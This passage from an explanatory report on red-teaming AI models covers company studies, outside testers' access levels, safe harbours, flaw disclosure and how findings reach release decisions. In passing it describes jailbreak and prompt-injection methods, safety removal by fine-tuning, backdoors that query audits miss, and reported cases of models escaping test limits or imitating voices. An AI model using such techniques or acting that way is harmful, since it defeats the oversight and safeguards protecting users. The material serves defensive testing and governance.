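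These in-house testers may be independent of the people who build the product, but they are not independent of the company.

### What the companies learned from attacking their own models

An early Anthropic study shows how hard it is to turn attacks into measurements. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers and asked them to "make the AI behave badly". At each turn, the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They used the workers' choices to train a model that estimates how harmless a reply is.

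The workers attacked models of three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), without knowing which model they had. Each size came in four versions:

- a plain language model
- a model given 14 sample conversations in which an assistant behaves well
- a model that drafted 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that scored as least harmful
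- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in this case meant training it to earn high scores from the scoring model

The version trained with human feedback became harder to attack as it grew, while the other three showed no trend with size. The sample conversations gave no clear protection, although they had reduced toxic replies in earlier tests with fixed prompts. The version that drafted 16 replies was the hardest to attack at every size, but often because it gave evasive answers.

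The main result depends on the scoring model, and the researchers had trained the feedback version to maximise that model's score. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The study is therefore better evidence that larger models learned to score well than that they became harder for people to attack. People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with one another and with the attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49.

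The set of attacks also had gaps. About 50 workers produced some 80 per cent of the attacks. Some workers, paid by the task, reused templates such as a request for an insulting term beginning with a given letter. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain malicious code, though the models had learned some Python. Anthropic's staff discovered informally that they could get harmful replies by asking the model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the published data. When workers asked how to build a bomb, the researchers did not know whether those workers had the expertise to judge the answer.

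OpenAI recruits outside specialists to test its models. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that the practice began in 2022 with the image generator DALL-E 2. Testers found that "visual synonyms", or substitute descriptions, could get sexually explicit images past the system's defences, which OpenAI strengthened before release. Scientists later assessed how well the o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked.

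This work is expensive, so OpenAI turns some findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, staff had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' own. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator had refused each forbidden prompt or rewritten it acceptably. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that testers can suffer psychological harm, that new attack methods can leak, and that early access may give testers an advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge how dangerous an answer is.

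Microsoft's team attacks finished products as well as models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from testing more than 100 products. They advise testers to start from what a system can do and where people will use it. A small model that cannot read encoded text, for example, hardly needs testing against encoded attacks. Attackers seldom need advanced mathematics, because simple methods like rewording a request or writing instructions on an image often work. Language models also make existing security risks worse and add new ones. In one case, a video-processing application had an outdated component, separate from the model, that let an attacker make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf.

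Bullwinkel and colleagues also conclude that automation lets a team test more widely, but that people still have to judge specialist answers, recognise offence in other cultures and decide how a chatbot should respond to someone in distress. Harms such as bias are common but difficult to measure, they say, partly because ordinary users can trigger them by accident. They do not expect the work ever to be complete, and aim in practice to make attacks take more effort than they are worth to the attacker.

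### Who decides what counts as harm

At OpenAI and Microsoft, what counts as a failure is an internal policy decision. When a tester sends OpenAI a finding, staff decide whether it breaks an existing company policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Microsoft's red team sets its categories of harm with the company's Office of Responsible AI.

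Outside the companies, whoever assembles the attack prompts often decides what counts as harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study led from IBM Research, is based on interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Ten reused existing datasets and generally inherited their definitions of harm. Some participants, whether reusing or building a dataset, also relied on their own judgement. One gave priority to illegal activity because he considered fake celebrity news less severe. Another, building a dataset about social stigmas, kept those that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A third removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known benchmark because he disagreed with the labels.

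Companies' definitions of harm also enter academic work through free tools. One participant used OpenAI's moderation service to search conversations for attacks, then kept only those whose replies Meta's Llama Guard classifier marked as harmful. The dataset would have excluded any harm that either tool did not detect.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners tend to leave out the setting in which people use the system, the course of a conversation, and the particular people at risk. Nineteen of the 22 worked on single prompts, although a chatbot that refuses a direct request may comply after several turns. Few asked whether children or older people faced different dangers. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, even though some harms depend on language and culture. When one participant asked a model whether long phone use would affect his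 eyesight, the answer in English was that he would inevitably ruin his vision, while the answer in Chinese was not to worry.

The study provides less evidence about the companies' own teams, because 15 participants were doctoral students and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. Company teams may have more specialist help, as OpenAI's use of scientists suggests. But their work is confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they avoid the same omissions.

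### How company practice reaches governments

Company red teams can influence policy most easily by publishing their methods. Microsoft's red team offers guidance on its website, including a method for threat modelling, a classification of machine-learning failures and a scale for ranking the severity of attacks. It also gives away PyRIT, a program for automating attacks. Officials drafting their first rules can take terms and procedures from this material. Ahmad and colleagues write that the red-teaming guidelines NIST was developing drew partly on methods from laboratories like OpenAI. But they cite NIST's public request for information, which shows that the agency asked for advice and not whose advice it took.

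Microsoft announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it and NIST are developing shared frameworks, datasets and procedures for adversarial testing under an agreement with CAISI. The work builds on research and tools from Microsoft's red team and gives NIST experience it would take years to acquire alone. It also gives Microsoft a say in methods that officials may later use on its products.

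Companies also act together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, days after the White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum published a definition of red-teaming in October 2023, and Microsoft reports contributing to the Forum's technical guidelines on subjects such as advanced cyber risks. The guidelines are not binding, but they can influence a regulator who wants to know what a careful developer does, because few other written accounts exist.

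People who move between AI companies and governments bring their methods with them. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote a 2022 DeepMind paper on using one language model to attack another, and later became chief scientist at UK AISI. Jade Leung left OpenAI's governance staff to become the institute's chief technology officer. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, moved in the other direction and joined Anthropic in 2025. Governments that want to test frontier models need staff who have worked on them, and in 2023 the companies employed most of those people. Hiring them gives governments the expertise to challenge a company's claims, but it may also bring in the industry's assumptions about which dangers matter.

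Companies have a more formal role through committees. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all joined the consortium that the US AI Safety Institute set up in 2024, whose tasks included developing guidelines for red-teaming. Microsoft also belongs to an informal OECD-led task force that is revising the Hiroshima reporting framework, including the questions Microsoft itself answers.

Companies also argue for rules in public. Graham called for industry-wide safety standards in a television interview, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*. In 2023 Microsoft told the British government that it supported a coordinated global licensing system for frontier models, according to the summary in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*.

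### From a voluntary test to a federal reporting rule

Tests for self-replication, a model's ability to make copies of itself, are the clearest example of a company practice that became a rule. By 2023, according to its *Red teaming and model evaluations*, Anthropic was letting the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, assess whether its models could accumulate resources, copy themselves and become hard to shut down. OpenAI had prioritised autonomous capabilities in red-teaming GPT-4, along with the natural sciences and cybersecurity.

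In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies agreed to pay particular attention to several risks, including self-replication. Anthropic says it supported including red-teaming in the commitments. A few companies had already chosen to red-team their models for self-replication. That October, Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of any such red-teaming. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

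The sequence does not prove that the companies wrote the rule, since officials drafted the order and could have learned of the risk from other advisers. Anthropic's account mentions support for red-teaming in general, not for this item. Still, the July commitments and the order's interim reporting clause both list biological weapons, cyber capabilities, the use of tools and self-replication. Only the commitments list bias and discrimination, even though the order's definition of red-teaming covers discriminatory outputs. The clause therefore stayed close to OpenAI's priorities in testing GPT-4 and left out the harms that had most concerned many outside researchers.

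### Expertise and self-interest

The reasons for relying on company teams are mainly practical. They can attack a model months before release, with and without its safeguards, and they have the computing power to repeat an attack thousands of times. They can also ask the engineers why an attack worked. Outsiders usually depend on access that the company can withdraw. One academic in the IBM study reported that OpenAI had banned his laboratory for breaking its terms of use, because the group's red-teaming research necessarily produced harmful content.

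In-house teams can also report findings their employers would rather not hear. In February 2025 a trial by Anthropic's red team indicated that a forthcoming version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. The company delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 10 days while the team studied the results, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising an investigation by TIME. Researchers at Microsoft have identified significant weaknesses in commonly used red-teaming metrics, and the company published that finding in its transparency report. Developers have good reasons to find serious flaws early, since a public failure can drive away customers and lead to regulation.

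Critics worry about what companies decide not to look for. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and wrote afterwards that a company organising a red-team exercise is predicting how its model will affect the world. Those predictions determine who joins the team, which scenarios they test and what the developer does afterwards. If the company fails to foresee a harm, or would rather not know about it, the exercise may produce no evidence either way. Companies may also choose not to publish what they find. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledged that most organisations have "strong counter-incentives" against sharing their findings, which may be offensive or embarrassing.

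Companies may also gain commercially from rules based on their own methods. A large developer that already pays for specialist red-teaming could cheaply comply with a law requiring it, while a smaller rival might not. Ahmad and colleagues concede that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to do this kind of testing at scale. Microsoft's support for licensing raises the same suspicion. This is a reason for legislators to ask smaller developers and independent researchers what a rule would cost them. It does not prove a bad motive, because licensing would burden Microsoft too and expensive testing may be necessary.

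A company can miss its own mistakes even when it wants to find them. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during cyber evaluations, and on 30 July it disclosed three security incidents. The automated search had missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator.

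The conflict of interest matters much more when a company's red team reports finding nothing than when it reports a problem. If the team reports that a model gave working instructions for a weapon, officials can take the finding seriously, because the company had little to gain by inventing it. The value of a report that the team found nothing depends on which harms it chose to test and how hard it tried, and the company controls both. It is therefore safer for governments to adopt companies' methods than their lists of harms or their definitions of an acceptable result. Ahmad and colleagues themselves write that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds". Officials will struggle to set those well without their own testers or access to outside testers who do not depend on the company's goodwill.

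## Choosing outside testers and giving them access

A company that brings in outside testers usually still decides whom to invite, which version they see, how long they have it and whether they may publish. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) sorts testers by their independence from the company. First-party testers are its own staff, second-party testers work for it under contract, and third-party testers have no contract with it. If the online pharmacy hires a team to attack its chatbot, the contract makes that team second-party. The pharmacy can only make testing easier or harder for third parties who choose to do it on their own.

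### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

Individual arrangements vary, but these are the usual ones for testers outside government:

| Tester | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication | What they tend to find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracted specialists | The developer | The developer | The developer, by contract | Dangerous or wrong answers in their own field |
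| Non-profit evaluators | Donors, the developer or both | Both sides, by negotiation | Both sides, by negotiation | Dangerous capabilities and signs of deception |
| Independent researchers | Universities, funders or the researchers themselves | The researcher | The researcher, at some legal risk | New attack methods, often effective on several models |
| Bug-bounty participants | The developer, for each accepted flaw | The developer | Mostly the developer | Repeatable flaws in the categories that earn a reward |
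| Members of the public | Organisers and sponsors, while participants volunteer | The organisers | The organisers, on terms agreed with developers | Failures that need no technical skill to provoke |

Contracted specialists are the best choice when judging an answer takes rare knowledge, such as whether a laboratory protocol would work. But they have little control over the job. OpenAI vets the members of its red-team network, commissions each project and chooses which members to ask, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year, which is enough time to answer the company's question but probably too little to discover that it should have asked a different one.

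Non-profit evaluators such as METR test models from several developers, so they can develop methods that a single contract would not pay for. But they negotiate each job separately. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers typically grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Anyone relying on an evaluator's report should check who paid for it, what access the evaluator requested but didn't get, and whether the developer could remove passages.

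Independent researchers choose what to study, and they have found attacks that company teams had missed or left open. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists such attacks, including prompts in languages with little training data, persuasion techniques used on people, and ways to remove a model's safety training through the developer's own customisation service.

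Bug bounties attract many more people, but the reward rules determine what they look for. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's security bounty paid for 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026. That month OpenAI (2026) added a bounty for safety problems that are not conventional security flaws. It covers, for example, text that hijacks a user's AI agent (a program that acts on the user's behalf) and makes it leak private information. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. One that works once in ten tries would earn no reward, even though a criminal who planted it where a thousand agents would read it could expect to hijack about a hundred.

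The same programme excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI holds private contests. In July 2026 the company doubled its reward, from $25,000 to $50,000, for a universal jailbreak that defeats a biosafety challenge OpenAI designed. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal jailbreaks that get past the filters on its deployed models. If nobody claims such a reward, outsiders learn little unless the company publishes how many people tried and for how long.

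### What members of the public can add

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that these events let the public evaluate only systems that companies have already built, with no direct say over those still in development. For instance, a participant could show that a benefits office's chatbot misleads disabled claimants, but could not question the decision to use one.

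Public events teach participants how generative AI fails and how to use it with those failures in mind, which is worthwhile even if they find nothing new. Singh and colleagues ask whether the public at such events is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". They want a broader public discussion of how much safety people can reasonably expect. It would draw on people's everyday experience of harm and happen early enough to change a design.

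Interviews and observation are good evidence of how organisers and testers understand their work, but they cannot show whether volunteers find more flaws per hour than specialists or whether companies fix what volunteers find. An organisation that wants public input on what its system should do would learn more by consulting people before it builds anything. A public event afterwards can still reveal failures that staff would not have thought to test for, as the rehearsal for the 2023 exercise at DEF CON did.

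### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

*Black-box access* means that testers can enter prompts and read the replies but see nothing of the model's internal workings. If an outside team has only this access to the pharmacy's finished chatbot, a leaked prescription proves that the product can leak. A refusal is harder to interpret because the team can't tell whether the model declined, a filter caught the prompt, or the interface cut off the reply, so it doesn't know which defence it would have to beat next.

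Developers can switch off the filters or supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers still only send prompts and read the replies, but they can now tell whether the model is refusing to answer or is unable to. If experts using the helpful-only version fail to get a usable weapon protocol, that is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability than many refusals from the public version. This doesn't show how well the safeguards work, so testers have to test those separately.

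The next level, *grey-box access*, reveals some of the model's internal calculations. A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a probability, and testers who can see these numbers can measure behaviour too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a harmful reply always begins with one word, and the model gives that word a probability of 1 in 100,000. A tester who can see the probabilities needs one query to find this out, while a tester who only reads replies needs about 300,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that word at least once. The method is harder to use when the model could word a harmful answer in thousands of ways, because the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

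Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, can bring back abilities that safety training has only hidden. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. This is relevant if customers will be able to fine-tune or download the model.

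*White-box access* covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), activations (the numbers it computes while answering) and gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in the input would alter the output, so a program can use gradients to find inputs that make the model fail, rather than relying on trial and error.

Activations can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot flatters users by adjusting its answers to their politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples of this. If a program trained on the activations cannot predict whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the auditor has stronger evidence that this kind of flattery will not occur. The evidence is not conclusive, because the model may hold the information in a form that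 the program failed to detect. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are still imperfect.

Testers can also ask for information about how the company built and tested the model, such as training data, code and the results of internal tests. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. Evaluators who know what the company has already tried can test something else, and those who can inspect the training data may be able to trace a fault to its source. Companies sometimes offer an assurance instead of this information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could report the statement but could not check it.

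Testers need enough time to make good use of this access. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. A drawback of long tests is that the developer may change the model before release.

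The labels for these levels are not standard. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access or something very close to it. Readers of a report that mentions only "grey-box testing" therefore can't tell whether the testers could fine-tune the model, so the report should list what the testers were able to do.

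### Is query access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than queries. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they will miss a backdoor (hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) unless they guess the trigger. Their choice of queries also biases the result. A developer who knows the queries can train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault. When a query does expose a failure, it gives little indication of the cause.

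"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that white-box methods, which use a model's internals, find more flaws even when the public can only query the model. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the internals of an open model, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. Real attackers can do the same, so an auditor restricted to queries may have weaker tools than they do.

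Google took a different view in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act. It wrote that there would always be "better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. But query access produces concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since a minimum may not be sufficient.

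Developers have a better case on security and trade secrets. Even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak a list of working jailbreaks. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time and can delay a release.

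Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model without taking a copy of it. They could run their analyses remotely on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room on its premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts could penalise leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Developers already accept a similar risk with their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

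The reply has gaps, and those who make it acknowledge some of them. Nobody has yet designed a remote interface that is both flexible enough for a thorough audit and fully secure, because some apparently harmless outputs would let a user reconstruct the weights. Companies may also have less control over visiting auditors than over their own staff. Charnock and colleagues, who relied on public information, found no case up to January 2026 of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model, so neither side can cite much experience. The same researchers think companies can already offer grey-box access with substantial supporting information, using existing legal and technical protections.

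The access a tester needs depends on the claim being tested. The pharmacy's claim that customers cannot extract one another's records is about the finished product, so the most direct test is to attack that product. To test a developer's claim that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, testers need at least a version with the safeguards removed, and preferably the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access is most useful when a release depends on testers finding nothing, because testers who can only query the model may miss a problem.

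### The legal risk for uninvited researchers

Independent researchers often break a company's rules by doing their work, because the terms of service usually forbid jailbreaks and harmful outputs. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers. In the case they describe, an artist investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing pictures, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave suspended users no refund and blocked their credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

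Researchers may also face lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Whether tricking a chatbot counts as unauthorised use is legally complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get round technical measures that protect copyrighted work. When OpenAI sought to dismiss the *New York Times*'s lawsuit, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

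The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and its protection for AI work is uncertain. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, a researcher who shows that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group may not have found a security flaw.

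Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers respond to the risk by choosing less sensitive subjects or sharing results only with close contacts. Others prefer models like Meta's Llama, which they can download and attack without an account. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. It leaves out people who gave up such research or never started, so it cannot show how much research the risk prevents.

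### The safe-harbour proposal and its uptake

Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies make two promises. Under the *legal safe harbour*, a company would not sue researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws, would treat their work as authorised, and would waive any conflicting terms of use. Under the *technical safe harbour*, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, offer an appeal, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, stop if they came across other people's data, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

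Criminals might claim to be researchers. The legal promise deals with this fairly well, because it protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. Account access is harder to manage, because a company has to decide at once whether someone asking about pathogens is dangerous. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Because a company could choose only a few partners or exclude its critics, they also propose a transparent appeals process.

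Under the proposal, a company can promise not to sue testers, but it can't guarantee that they won't be prosecuted. Possessing some material, such as sexual images of children, is a crime even for a tester. Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours for both research and auditing, but would protect auditors only if they follow established good practice, so that the protection does not excuse careless work.

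Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal promise to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty partly provides the broader scope that critics had asked for.

In the bug-bounty policy it published on 7 May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who report flaws in good faith. But Anthropic judges good faith in its "sole determination", and Longpre and colleagues had called independent judgement of good faith the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. The policy covers infrastructure and code, directs reports of jailbreaks to a separate address, and does not mention account suspensions. Researchers may publish only after Anthropic confirms in writing, and the policy itself sets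 no deadline for that confirmation. However, Anthropic promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

In January 2026, HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for companies to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that sign up agree not to sue over authorised AI research and to support researchers if someone else does. CyberScoop named no company that had joined when it reported the launch, and the field for it on Anthropic's HackerOne page was still empty in May. Under HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research, the company and the researcher are supposed to settle disputes about good faith by common professional practice, which is fairer to researchers than letting the company decide.

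### Flaws that several companies share

A safe harbour protects the person who finds a flaw but does not ensure that everyone affected learns about it. The same attack often works on models from several developers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers found a way to extract training data and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw.

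*Coordinated disclosure*, which is routine in software security, is meant to prevent this. Someone who finds a flaw tells the affected companies privately, they fix it, and the details are published after an agreed delay. In March 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors proposed adapting it to AI. Researchers would fill in a standard report giving the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and, where relevant, how often it occurs. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass the report to every affected developer, supplier and agency, and set the delay before publication. Companies would pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws, and accept anonymous reports.

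*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. There was little evidence that developers published reports or shared them with competitors. Many AI researchers did not know the reporting channels existed.

The team built a single form, with six required fields and up to 30 in all, that can send one report to many recipients. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form ends the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop the system, and several of the organisations involved have committed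 to connecting to it. The researchers have tested the form with people who had found real flaws, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Agreeing to receive reports this way also doesn't commit a developer to not suing the sender.

Sinha and colleagues oppose creating a separate disclosure centre for AI. They argue that attackers take the easiest way into a system, whether through the model or ordinary software, so existing security institutions should handle both. The paper's lead authors work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT, one of those institutions. Their argument is still reasonable, because whoever finds a leak at the pharmacy may not know whether the model or the login page caused it. FLARE-AI offers a compromise, because its reports can go to CERT as well as to AI developers. Bias and bad medical advice, however,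 fit less easily into a system designed for software flaws.

### What tester and host owe each other

Cybersecurity has long experience of letting strangers attack important systems without ending up in court. Much of it depends on *rules of engagement*, a document that the tester and the host organisation agree before the attack. Sinha and colleagues use it to set out what each side owes the other:

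| The host's duties | The red team's duties |
| --- | --- |
| Define the scope, the likely attackers and the evidence it wants | Advise on these from experience, then follow the agreed rules |
| Give good-faith testers reasonable legal protection | Act in good faith and stay within the agreed limits |
| Set a disclosure policy and allow publication after a grace period | Report flaws according to that policy |
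| Settle who will inform other affected parties, and keep the team up to date | Inform them if that is its job, and otherwise consider following up |

After the test, the red team also has to demonstrate the flaw and describe its risk fairly, and the host has to work with the team on a remedy. Sinha and colleagues say that AI companies' policies often fail to protect researchers, and that researchers often skip normal disclosure or test attacks that no realistic adversary would use. Drawing on an earlier review, they note that none of 99 papers on AI red-teaming reported a stage for agreeing terms before the test, and that none of 69 papers on cyber red-teaming described an attack on an AI component. Published papers may not reflect what commercial teams do, but judging by these figures, the two professions appear to have had little contact.

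These duties assume that the tester and host deal with each other directly. An independent researcher has no host to negotiate with, so the company's published policy has to serve as the rules of engagement, and details such as who judges good faith and when a researcher may publish matter a great deal. For a contracted team, the pharmacy can write those details into the agreement before testing starts, along with the access, the time allowed and the team's right to report that either was inadequate.

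Disclosure, one of these duties, is harder to carry out with AI. Programmers can often fix a software flaw with a small code change, and a 90-day delay gives them time to do it, but many well-known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier, for more than a decade with little progress in stopping them. For such flaws, Sinha and colleagues recommend longer disclosure periods, coordination among more parties, and several layers of protection around the model, such as the limits on what the pharmacy's database will release.

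## From finding to release decision inside a company

Suppose the pharmacy's red team finds a leak three weeks before launch. A tester tells the chatbot that she is collecting a prescription for her housebound father and gives the invented customer's name. In 6 of 200 tries, the reply contains the planted word. For the finding to have any effect, someone has to record it, judge how serious it is, give it to a person who can fix it, check the fix and decide whether the company can accept the remaining risk.

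### The path of one finding

The tester logs the leak the same day, with the version, the settings and all 200 tries, in a register the product team can't delete entries from. A security lead from outside that team rates it severe, because prescriptions are private and the attack needs only a name. If the pharmacy forbids launching while a severe finding is open, a product manager who can't get the leak fixed in time may try to get its rating lowered.

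Two teams could fix the flaw. The chatbot team can instruct the model to refuse requests made on behalf of relatives, and the database team can restrict each session to the records of the person who has logged in. The security lead makes the head of the database team responsible for the fix, because that change would hold even if someone persuaded the model to ignore its instructions. The database change will take five weeks, so the chatbot team adds its instruction in the meantime. Anthropic described a similar arrangement in its safeguard plans of October 2024. If it could not patch a jailbreak immediately, it would adjust the model's prompting until then and pass difficult cases to human reviewers.

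The original testers then repeat the attack with new stories about carers, neighbours and nurses. The engineers who wrote the fix shouldn't run this retest, because they would tend to try the cases they already had in mind. Suppose the leak now occurs once in 600 tries. The testers also check that customers can still look up their own prescriptions, since a chatbot that refuses everybody would also pass the retest.

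Organisations do not have to address every risk their red teams identify, as Majumdar and colleagues point out, but someone should openly accept the risk that remains. At the pharmacy, this could be the chief pharmacist, who would have to answer for a leak. It should not be the product manager, whose target is the launch date. The written acceptance gives the measured rate and expires on the day the database change is due. The chief executive can then approve the launch, postpone it, or launch without the prescription lookup.

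| Step | Who should decide | How the finding gets lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging | The tester | It stays in a chat message or a contractor's slides |
| Severity rating | A safety or security lead outside the product team | Someone lowers the rating to satisfy a launch rule |
| Assignment | The same lead, who names one owner | Two teams each assume the other is handling it |
| Mitigation | The owner | The stopgap quietly becomes permanent |
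| Retest | The testers who found the flaw | They repeat only the original prompt |
| Accepting the remaining risk | An executive who would answer for the harm | Nobody decides, and the launch goes ahead |
| Sign-off | The chief executive or a named deputy | The summary omits the open findings |

The red team probably shouldn't have a veto, because colleagues would then press it to soften its findings, but it needs a way to take an ignored finding directly to a board committee. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, provides a similar channel for breaches of the policy. Staff can report them anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, or to an executive who does not report to that officer. The board receives quarterly updates. Testers would need another channel if someone mishandled their findings without breaching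 the policy.

### Rating a real jailbreak

Anthropic had to deal with a serious finding in public in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a system card that described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". A jailbreak technique then prompted the US government to impose export controls, and customers lost access to the model. By the time the model returned, Anthropic had added a classifier, a program that screens for forbidden content. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". Because that figure comes from retesting one known technique, it gives little idea of how well the classifier would block a new one.

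Anthropic wrote afterwards that there was no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, which made it hard for developers and governments to discuss one in consistent terms. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Quartz (2026) reported. As IT Brief New Zealand describes the scale, assessors score four things:

- how much the jailbreak gives attackers beyond what public tools already offer
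- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little skill or effort it takes to turn it into a practical attack
- how easily others could discover it

They add the scores to get an initial rating, from informational for a total of zero to critical for the highest totals. Because the scores are added, a well-known and easy trick can earn points even if it gives attackers almost nothing new. Someone therefore has to review the total, and the company should record who changed a rating and why.

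Companies continue to make decisions about safeguards after release. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Loosening a filter calls for the same retest and sign-off as a launch, because some of the removed blocks may have been stopping real attacks.

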